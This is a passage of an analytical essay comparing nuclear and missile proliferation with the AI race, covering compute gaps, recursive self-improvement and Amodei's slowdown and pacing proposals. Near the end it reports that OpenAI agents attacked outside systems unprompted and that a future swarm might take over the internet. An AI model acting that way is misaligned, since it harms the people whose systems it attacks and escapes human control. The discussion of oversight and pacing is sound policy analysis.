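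The treaty's effect is very hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Some joined with no interest in the bomb, while others gave up real ambitions under pressure, and both appear in the data as members without weapons. In 2016, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to solve this problem by comparing members with non-members that had seemed equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons each year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. If these are the chances of starting a programme and they stay constant for ten years, about 11% of members and 50% of non-members would start one. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical one so far, but warns that a state planning a bomb has a strong reason to hide the signs the comparison depends on.

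There are also only ten successes in history to learn from, so reclassifying one or two can change a study's result. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, note that secret programmes have uncertain start and end dates, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under other plausible dates. They also say the studies overlook prestige and the power of bureaucracies. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, agrees with Mark Bell's assessment that most quantitative studies explain the pattern weakly and fail to predict cases outside their data. The associations are therefore more useful as clues than as forecasts, and the individual histories matter at least as much.

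### Supply, protection, promises and indifference

Most states probably never wanted nuclear weapons enough to test the controls on their spread. Debs and Monteiro (2016) open *Nuclear Politics* with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Brazil was developing its own enrichment technology at the time. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that most countries came to see nuclear weapons as a waste of money and scientific talent, and that this is a major reason the weapons spread so slowly.

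A state that faces threats has less reason to build a bomb if an ally protects it. West Germany and Japan could have built one, but both relied on the United States. An alliance also gives the protector leverage, which the United States used to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But Britain and France built bombs despite having a guarantee through NATO, partly because they doubted that an American president would risk New York to save London or Paris.

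Supply controls matter for the few states that want nuclear weapons and need foreign help to build them. Libya's failure suggests that controls can delay such a state by years, but Pakistan's success suggests that a determined one will often succeed eventually. Trade in peaceful nuclear technology can also undermine these controls. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and finds that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced threats. Gartzke and Kroenig report a similar finding about technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, in their introduction to a journal issue on proliferation.

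*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) disagrees, arguing that although a nuclear energy programme gives a state more technical ability, it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since many cooperation agreements never led to a power station. Even on Fuhrmann's evidence, civilian help can rarely have led to a bomb, because there were thousands of agreements and fewer than ten new nuclear states.

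The treaty's effect is the hardest to isolate. It gave states that had already decided against the bomb some assurance that their neighbours had too, which would have made the decision easier to keep. Sweden had the industry to build a weapon and had done serious research on one, but it dropped the idea in the 1960s and ratified the treaty in 1970. The treaty can't have caused Sweden's change of mind, though it may have made it permanent. Weak demand and American protection seem to explain most of the gap between Kennedy's 25 nuclear powers and the real number. Controls and the treaty seem to have mainly affected a smaller group of undecided or determined states.

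### New members and renewed rivalry

After a nuclear race appears to settle, another state can acquire the bomb, or established rivals can start racing again. Predictions of runaway proliferation concerned the first possibility. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described chains in which one state's bomb would provoke the next, including one that ran from India through Pakistan and Iran to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and beyond. A short chain of this kind did occur. China's test gave India a reason to build a bomb, and India's test gave Pakistan one. No other state in the predicted chain has built a bomb, and neither South Korea nor Japan has so far built one in response to North Korea's. Hymans warns that fears of a cascade lend themselves to exaggeration and overreaction.

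As forecasters had expected, new nuclear states did little to close the gap with the leaders. Britain, France, Israel and the others stopped at arsenals far smaller than those of the United States and the Soviet Union. An older level of capability was enough for their purposes, because a bomb that can destroy a city deters an enemy even if the enemy has a hundred better ones.

The hydrogen bomb is one of the clearest historical cases of established rivals starting to race again. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and was pursuing hydrogen-bomb research slowly when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October a committee of scientific advisers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb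 in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. In 1949 the Soviet Union was still far behind, with one tested device against well over a hundred American bombs, but it had come close enough to change American plans.

A rival can have this effect even when it is much further behind than the leader thinks. In 1957 US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961, but it had only four. Yusuf writes that exaggerated forecasts of Soviet strength gave the American security establishment a reason to build far more weapons than deterrence required, though the forecasts also helped the case for arms control.

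New technology then weakened one of the first agreements. In 1972 the two sides froze the number of their missile launchers, which were easy to count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun in 1970 to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union deployed its own version within a few years, and both arsenals grew while the freeze was in force.

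A third power can upset an agreement too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In 2020 the Pentagon had estimated it in the low 200s. China is still far behind, but its growth can make a two-sided limit impossible. Let $A$, $R$ and $C$ be the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. If the United States insists on matching both rivals together and Russia insists on matching the United States, then

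$$A = R + C \quad \text{and} \quad R = A,$$

which is possible only if $C = 0$. Neither country has to take such a rigid view, since a force that can survive an attack deters whatever the other side's numbers are. But the closer they come to thinking this way, the harder it is to agree on a limit.

New START expired in February 2026, only partly because of China. The treaty allowed one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

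It is not yet clear whether this has reopened the race. Days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva said Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state television, adds that the envoy acknowledged Washington had not announced a direct increase in warheads. The ability to reload missiles is a legacy of the 1970s, and it would let either side deploy more warheads quickly.

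Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained negotiations.

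### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The best parallel between nuclear weapons and AI is that both depend on a scarce physical input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares advanced AI chips with uranium. Governments can count and withhold both, unlike ideas or software, and both are supplied through a limited number of facilities. Large data centres are also hard to hide, as the first enrichment plants were.

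*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) studies how inspectors checked compliance with nuclear agreements. It concludes that, with enough preparation, checking an agreement on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips need not be harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets. Seeing a building doesn't show what happens inside it, which is how American analysts missed China's progress with uranium.

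AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. An AI model's weights are the finished product, so a newcomer that downloads them needs only the chips to run the model.

Demand differs almost as much. Sweden gave up very little income by not building nuclear weapons, and the NPT offered states like it peaceful nuclear technology in return. The same AI model may write software for a bank and help with a cyberattack, so there is no separate peaceful version to offer. New AI competitors can also seek the kind of revenue the leading companies earn, which no one could have earned by selling bombs. Weak demand, which probably did most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, is therefore missing in AI.

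Nuclear diplomacy also had more time. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear test, and by then only five states had openly tested a bomb. The best open-weight AI models trail the frontier by months, and AI would change many times during a 23-year treaty negotiation.

Any limit on AI would also have to keep changing, because the compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen much faster than the amount of fissile material in a bomb. Suppose governments agree to inspect every training run above $10^{26}$ operations because models of that size are dangerous. If training methods improve threefold a year, three years later a developer could reach the same capability with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly what DeepSeek used for R1. To catch the same danger, inspectors would have to cover runs one twenty-seventh as large, which many more companies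 could afford. Nuclear inspectors faced a slower version of this problem when centrifuges replaced the first enrichment plants.

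## How did missile technology spread despite supplier controls?

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel early and then falls unpowered towards its target. A state can buy one, take it apart and copy it, whereas a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which is hard to make and almost impossible to buy. About 30 states now have ballistic missiles, more than three times as many as have nuclear weapons.

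### From the V-2 to the Scud

Germany began firing V-2 missiles at London in September 1944. Each could carry a one-tonne warhead about 320 kilometres. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Soviet specialists had already left for Poland that August to find the remains of German rockets, and Helmut Gröttrup, a leading V-2 engineer, joined the Soviet effort a year later. The United States took parts for about 100 missiles, along with Wernher von Braun and more than 100 of his colleagues. Both countries began by test-firing German-made missiles, according to *Rozprzestrzenianie rakiet balistycznych*, a Polish study of how the weapons spread.

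The Soviet Union started by copying the V-2 and flew its version in 1948. Its own engineers then developed the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, which flew in 1957. Open Nuclear Network's *The Next 50 Years of Missile Proliferation* (2021) puts the R-7's capacity at 5.5 tonnes over 8,000 kilometres.

The Soviet Union also built the Scud, a short-range missile that a truck could carry and launch, and sold it to friendly governments. The export version had about the same range and payload as the V-2. Egypt, one of the buyers, fired three at Israeli positions in the Sinai in 1973.

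### How North Korea copied the Scud

North Korea wanted missiles that could reach all of South Korea, but the Soviet Union refused to sell them. A joint project with China collapsed in 1978 after the Chinese general behind it lost his post. North Korea then turned to Egypt, which had fallen out with Moscow and supplied a few of its Scuds. *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (Bermudez, 1999) dates the transfer to 1979 or 1980.

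North Korea apparently never launched these missiles. Its engineers used them as models and had prototypes ready by early 1984. Three of that year's six known test flights failed. The prototypes probably combined North Korean bodies and fuel tanks with engines and guidance systems from the original Scuds. Small-scale production began in 1985. Full production followed in 1986, six or seven years after the Egyptian missiles arrived. *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (Wertz and Lewis, 2013) dates their arrival to 1982 or 1983, which would shorten the gap to three or four years.

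Nobody outside North Korea knows how much of this it did alone. China trained some of its engineers and supplied machine tools. Robert Schmucker, a German aerospace engineer, argued that nearly everything in North Korea's missiles came from Russia, whereas American intelligence credited North Korea with designing its own longer-range missiles. That dispute has run since the 1990s, and it may also take a long time to settle how much of Chinese AI developers' progress came from distillation.

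North Korea then built longer-range missiles, reaching about 600 kilometres with a modified Scud and 1,200 with the Nodong, which has an enlarged Scud engine. But it couldn't build a practical intercontinental missile from Scud engines, or from a second Soviet engine that it copied later. It succeeded only with a third, a variant of the Soviet RD-250, and first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, 60 years after the R-7 flew. Copying had let it match old missiles within a few years, but each large step beyond that seems to have needed another foreign design.

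### Customers become suppliers

In 1985, during its war with Iraq, Iran agreed to help finance North Korea's missile programme in exchange for technology and the option to buy missiles. In June 1987 it ordered 90 to 100 North Korean copies of the Scud as part of a $500 million arms deal, which apparently included help with an assembly plant. It fired about 77 of them at Iraqi cities over 52 days in 1988. Egypt, which had supplied the original Scuds, received the documents it needed to make North Korea's version. The United Arab Emirates bought 25 of the missiles in 1989, but disliked their quality and put them into storage.

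In the 1990s North Korea supplied its Nodong missile to Pakistan and Iran, and Iran later became a supplier itself. Maitre and Héau (2020), in *Current Trends in Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, report that Syria has used Iranian technology to make its own version of the Fateh-110 missile since 2008. They add that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, have hit Saudi Arabia with missiles apparently derived from Iran's Qiam, a modernised Scud.

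| Recipient | What it received | What it made later | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | V-2 parts and engineers, 1945 | Copy of the V-2, 1948 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | V-2 parts and engineers, 1945 | Intercontinental missile, 1957 | 12 |
| United States | V-2 parts and engineers, 1945 | Redstone, a larger missile from von Braun's team, 1953 | 8 |
| North Korea | A few Scuds, about 1980 | Scud copy in full production, 1986 | 6 |
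| North Korea | A few Scuds, about 1980 | Intercontinental missile, 2017 | 37 |
| Iran | North Korean Scuds, 1987 | Solid-fuel Sejjil, with a range of at least 1,500 km, 2008 | 21 |

North Korea and Iran both received more foreign help after their first deliveries, so the longer intervals don't measure what either could have done with the first delivery alone.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

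American officials began to worry about such programmes in the late 1970s. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists several causes, including a South Korean missile test in 1978 and Iraq's attempt to buy old rocket stages from Italy in 1979. In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced common export rules, the Missile Technology Control Regime. It has since grown to 35 members, most recently India, which joined in 2016.

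The rules are strictest for anything that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly the payload and range of a Scud missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* explains that the regime's founders considered 500 kilograms the minimum weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres the shortest useful distance for a strategic strike.

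Category I covers complete missiles and drones above the threshold and their main parts, such as engines and guidance systems. Members should almost always refuse to export these, and should never export the factories that make them. Category II covers less capable systems with a range of at least 300 kilometres, as well as materials and components that often have civilian uses. Members judge those sales case by case, considering how the buyer says it will use the goods and whether that is believable.

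Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime make their own export decisions, and none can veto another's sale. The regime has no penalties, although American law provides for sanctions on some violators. Members are supposed to tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't just go to another country. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a 2002 American audit that found 65% of members were not reporting refusals on time.

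Members can also sell missiles below the threshold more freely. Russia's own Iskander missile can fly 400 to 500 kilometres, but the version it sold to Armenia and Algeria has a range of 280 kilometres. Similarly, when the United States restricted AI chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just within the limits.

### One project stopped, another supplier found

The usual example of the regime's success is Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 900 kilometres that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together in the 1980s. Much of the technology came from European companies whose governments had helped found the regime, so the regime could cut off supplies the project needed. Egypt pulled out in 1989. Argentina, which was short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, cancelled the missile in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993.

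*Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) gives the regime part of the credit, along with diplomatic and economic pressure. An older Arms Control Association article is much harsher, calling the regime's success in keeping missiles from carrying weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best", though it mentions that supporters cite Condor II.

Egypt's next step supports some of that scepticism. NTI's *North Korea's Scud Story* recounts that after the joint project failed, Egypt imported Scud technology from North Korea, using expertise that it had helped North Korea acquire. The regime could stop only projects that depended on its members, but North Korea was not a member, and it needed the money. The regime may still have had some effect, because a stretched Scud is a worse missile than Condor II was meant to be.

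China stayed outside the Missile Technology Control Regime and gave Pakistan important help with missiles. In 2000 it promised to stop helping other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and in 2004 it applied to join the regime. Members rejected its application because Chinese companies were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea.

The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry concludes in *Beyond the MTCR* that the Missile Technology Control Regime may weaken a state's determination to build missiles for a time but cannot prevent it from building them in the end. Maitre and Héau find that missile sales fell sharply after 2000, partly because of better export controls, but that the controls also pushed some buyers to make their own missiles. Refusing to sell missiles to a country achieves very little once it can make them itself.

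An ally's influence can restrain a country's missile development for longer than export rules alone. Under American pressure, South Korea agreed in 1979 to limit the range of its missiles to 180 kilometres. As North Korea's missiles improved, the United States agreed to raise the limit to 300 kilometres in 2001 and 800 in 2012, then to end it in 2021.

### Has the number of missile states grown?

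The number of states with ballistic missiles has changed little in 20 years. *The Declining Ballistic Missile Threat, 2005* (Cirincione, 2005) counted 25 besides the five recognised nuclear powers, or 30 in total. Maitre and Héau also put the number at around 30, based on the 2023 edition of *The Military Balance*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' yearly inventory of armed forces. The Arms Control Association lists 31.

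These totals combine very different arsenals. Of Cirincione's 25 states, 17 had nothing better than Scud-Bs or similar missiles, many of them old and in poor condition. He therefore also counted the states that were developing missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometres, again excluding the five nuclear powers.

| | States with such programmes |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India, Iraq, Israel, Libya, South Africa |
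| 2005 | India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |

Six states had left the list and three had been added. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their programmes and joined the regime, while war and inspections ended Iraq's. The three additions were North Korea and the two customers that bought its Nodong missile, so one determined outsider offset half of the departures. Controls seem to have worked best on states that had something to gain from good relations with the suppliers.

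Cirincione thought the threat was receding and criticised an official American commission, which had warned in 1998 that a country with a good Scud industry could fly an intercontinental missile within about five years of deciding to. North Korea, whose programme Cirincione called primitive, did fly one, but 19 years after that warning, so the commission was far too pessimistic about how long it would take.

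Demand also spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, studied 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that the more of a state's neighbours had missiles, the more likely it was to acquire them. South Korea, for example, started a missile programme because North Korean rockets could reach Seoul, and that programme helped persuade North Korea to start its own.

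### How cheap weapons changed the contest

Half of the Scuds fired at a target are expected to miss by more than 500 to 800 metres, so the missile is useful mainly against something as large as a city. Better accuracy used to require guidance systems that few countries could make. Satellite navigation and cheap motion sensors now allow poorer states and armed groups to achieve good accuracy. Iran, for example, made the Fateh-110 by adding guidance to a heavy artillery rocket.

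Cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, have also spread. Alberque and Wright count three states that had them in 1987, and 23 states and one armed group in 2021. Their count must cover only missiles for hitting targets on land, because North Korea already had anti-ship cruise missiles in the 1960s.

The cheapest option is a drone that flies into its target and explodes. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, estimates that Iran's Shahed drones cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each. A Shahed-136 can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, much farther than a Scud, but carries only about 50 kilograms of explosive. That payload is below the limit the regime's founders chose with nuclear warheads in mind.

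Iran used these weapons against far richer opponents in two wars. JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) reports that Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles and 1,084 drones at Israel during 12 days in June 2025. Most of the missiles did no damage, but stopping them used up a large part of the American and Israeli stocks of interceptor missiles.

The second war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran hit back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Drones made up about 71% of the strikes on the region in the first eight days of March, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones.

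At AGSI's prices, those drones cost between $36 million and $57 million. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so firing one at each drone would have cost $5.7 billion, at least 100 times as much. The actual cost was lower because defenders can also use aircraft, guns and cheaper missiles. Still, Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) estimated at the end of March that the Gulf states had used at least 2,400 interceptors, close to their known prewar stocks.

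Against Israel, Iran relied more on ballistic missiles. Israel's defences stopped almost 90% of the 650 medium-range missiles fired at it (Breaking Defense, 2026), but the exchange seems to have used up a larger share of the available American interceptors than of Iran's missiles.

Iran did not come close to matching American power. US forces fired more than 13,000 munitions at Iranian targets, and Iran's launches dropped by 80 to 90% after the first days. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* found little evidence that Iranian attacks had seriously restricted American operations. But it estimated that the United States spent $26.1 billion on munitions, and it cited a count of 228 damaged structures at American bases. Satellite images showed no stray craters, so Iran's weapons were far more accurate than the Scuds of 1988.

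The cost advantage may not last. Ukraine shoots down Shaheds with small interceptor drones that cost $2,000 to $4,000 and, according to Ukrainian officials, succeed more than 60% of the time. If an interceptor costs $c$ and hits with probability $p$, the average cost of each drone destroyed is

$$\frac{c}{p} = \frac{\$2{,}000}{0.6} \text{ to } \frac{\$4{,}000}{0.6} \approx \$3{,}300 \text{ to } \$6{,}700.$$

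That is well below the price of a Shahed, but the defender also has to pay for radars and trained crews and keep them near everything worth protecting.

Russia and the United States, long leaders in missile technology, have both copied Iran's Shahed drone. Russia bought Shaheds from Iran after invading Ukraine and now builds its own version, the Geran-2. Debris found in the Emirates suggests that Iran may have used a Russian-made one there in March 2026, so Russia may already be supplying Iran. The American version, called LUCAS, had not reached mass production when CSIS added up the cost of the war.

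### What carries over to AI

A newcomer that downloads an open-weight model starts with a working product, much like North Korea when it got Scuds from Egypt. But weights are much easier to copy than missiles, since North Korea needed factories and several years to reproduce the Scud. Distillation is more like trying to build a missile after only seeing one fly. Neither method has a close equivalent in making fissile material.

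Former customers have become suppliers in AI as well, and much faster. Scud technology took 15 years to pass from Egypt, which bought the missiles in 1973, through North Korea to Iran, which used it to attack Baghdad. In AI, many Chinese laboratories built on Meta's Llama models, and in March 2026, about three years after the first Llama, the American coding tool Cursor was using Kimi, a Chinese model.

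The regime's record suggests that export controls on AI would be most effective on buyers that depend on the participating suppliers and want to stay on good terms with them. Such controls suit chips fairly well, though, as with missiles, a buyer that can't get them has more reason to develop its own. They suit published weights badly, because a single developer outside an agreement can supply the whole world with one release, whereas North Korea had to build and ship every missile it sold.

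Missiles differ from AI in how much an old capability is worth. A Scud could do little more in 1988 than a V-2 could in 1944, but it could still destroy a building in Baghdad, because cities had not become any harder to hit. North Korea's intercontinental missile came 60 years after the first ones and can still threaten the United States, which has spent heavily on missile defences partly because it expected that threat. A country decades behind in missile technology can therefore still change a leading country's plans.

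An AI developer that far behind would have almost no effect on the race unless the leaders had stopped advancing. Its model could still help someone attack computers whose owners haven't fixed known flaws. But defenders can use newer models to find and repair those flaws, so a given model may become less dangerous over time, which is mostly not true of a given missile.

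## Could today's leaders close the race, by pulling ahead or by agreement?

An AI developer several years behind has little effect on the leaders while they keep advancing. The leaders could therefore try to end the race by moving so fast that nobody can catch up. They could instead agree to slow down, but that works only if the followers don't catch up in the meantime.

By early December 2026 the leaders seemed to be pulling ahead. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, pointed out that Artificial Analysis's index no longer had a Chinese model in its top ten. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed the index in late October, adding harder software and science tasks and more secret questions, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. Qi thinks the new version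 measures the right things. If so, some of this gap already existed in the summer, but the old version didn't show it.

### How could a lead grow by itself?

The usual explanation of how a leader could pull ahead is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats it as a matter of degree. Laboratories have used AI to write code for years. Models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close.

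Suppose Northgate needs 12 months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of the research that follows. The second model then takes 6 months and the third takes 3. Quill has the same resources but started six months later. When Northgate finishes its first model in month 12, Quill is half a model behind. When Northgate finishes its third in month 21, Quill is one and a half models behind, although the lag is still six months. (The doubling can't continue for long, since it would produce infinitely many models by month 24.)

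Automation alone therefore makes a lag matter more without lengthening it, but a difference in compute lengthens it because automated researchers need chips to run on. Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. Speed rises less than compute because many experiments can't start until others have finished. Both numbers fit a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute ($\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.9$). If Quill worked 1.9 times more slowly than Northgate, it would need nearly 23 months for its first model and would finish in month 29, long after Northgate's third.

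Parrack's nine-to-one ratio compares the total compute of the United States and China, and he argues that the gap would matter even if both countries did research at the same speed. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and China and an American laboratory each put half a unit into research, China has 0.5 units left for running AI workers in companies and the armed forces. The United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

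Parrack himself raises the objection that China could reduce the research gap by pooling its compute in one national project. If the largest American laboratory held a quarter of American compute, it would have only 2.25 times as much as the pooled Chinese project. By the square-root rule, its research would be 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project's.

Comparisons between individual companies vary a lot depending on which ones are chosen. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but those two are much smaller than Alibaba.

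Before automated research became a big part of the debate, CNAS (2025) argued that a compute lead would reinforce itself, because the country with the most compute can train the best systems, use them widely and run the experiments that reveal more efficient methods. CNAS expected the leader's advantage to grow as export controls took effect. The lags measured up to mid-2026 showed little sign of this, but the controls had large gaps at the time.

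How fast a lead grows also depends on how much of the research AI can do. The drastic speed-up that Amodei has seen since the summer doesn't require models to work alone. A model can save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments, even if it has no good ideas. But research speed then still depends partly on people, so a doubling with every model, as in Northgate's case, is probably too much to expect for now.

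### What does a leader gain by withholding its best model?

A leader with an unusually good research model can keep it for its own staff, so that followers can't distill it or use it as a research assistant. If Northgate uses each new model internally for four months before selling it, Quill learns from each one four months later than it otherwise would. Qi believes that American companies are already trying to reduce the spread of their capabilities to make followers rely on their own models, data and methods.

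Each time Northgate withheld its best model, it would lose four months of that model's sales, and it might also lose customers if Ostler sold something better in the meantime. A leader can afford this more easily when its older models are still ahead of everyone else's. Withholding is therefore mostly a way to extend an existing lead.

Keeping a leading model for internal use also makes the lead harder for outsiders to check. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes internal use as a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI, and notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly behind a series of break-ins that summer. If the race ended because one company had a much better model that nobody else could see, outsiders would have to trust the company's account of how carefully it was using the model.

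### What could shrink the lead again?

Theft could be the fastest way for a follower to close the gap. A follower that copied the weights of Northgate's unreleased model would gain the whole benefit of the research in an afternoon. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models this way, and says the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against government spies. Withholding a model prevents customers from distilling it but makes it more attractive to thieves. A thief would still need chips to run the model, so the leader would keep its compute advantage.

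Better Chinese chips would also reduce that advantage, though they would take longer. Rhodium Group compared American compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. Under the transactional policy, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, it closes off chip rentals and smuggling and stops licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China.

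| American policy | Advantage in 2027 | Advantage in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking does badly | Advantage in 2030 if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

By 2030, the American advantage depends about as much on Chinese factories' production as on American policy. It would be no bigger with strict controls and strong Chinese production than with loose controls and weak production. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between strict and loose controls is most likely. It also says either policy makes sense only if smuggling ends, which has been difficult to achieve. The Commerce Department stalled for months before blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, in late November.

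Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November, argued against the strict policy. He saw recursive self-improvement as another normal step in AI development and thought tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. Nvidia had a lot of Chinese revenue at stake, but the missile record gives some support to his claim about self-reliance, since states that couldn't buy missiles often learned to make them.

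Automation also helps followers. Once Quill has a model as good as the one that sped up Northgate's research, it gets the same speed-up for the same compute. It may not need to build this model, because it can rent an old Northgate model or download an open one. As in the example with equal resources, Quill would then stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grew. The lag would lengthen too only if Northgate had something that Quill couldn't buy or copy a few months later, and for now that is mainly chips.

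### What does Amodei propose?

Amodei runs one of the three companies most likely to pull ahead, yet in September 2026 he called for all of them to slow down. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

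He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. Now an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, in his view. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
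2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step resolves nothing by itself, but the second would be hard to enforce without it, because Northgate won't slow down for long if it suspects Ostler is secretly training at full speed.

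In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build advanced AI first. He thinks any federal law should set a minimum that US states can exceed, and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause by carelessness.

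The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

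A company that waits can keep working with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, the company then loses the equivalent of 7 days' work at its current pace, and in a 60-to-90-day wait it loses 30 to 45 days. If the new model made research three times as fast, the same waits would lose it 28 days and 120 to 180 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when automation is advancing fastest, which is presumably its purpose, but that is also when the company would gain most by breaking it.

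In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting compute instead. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. It would then move compute from capability research to safety work and serving customers. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of compute, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", their term for runaway self-improvement, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

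A cap of this kind lets companies keep earning money from their models. But Larsen and Dean admit that it is hard to classify research as safety or capabilities work, because much safety research also makes models more capable.

### Who else wants to slow down?

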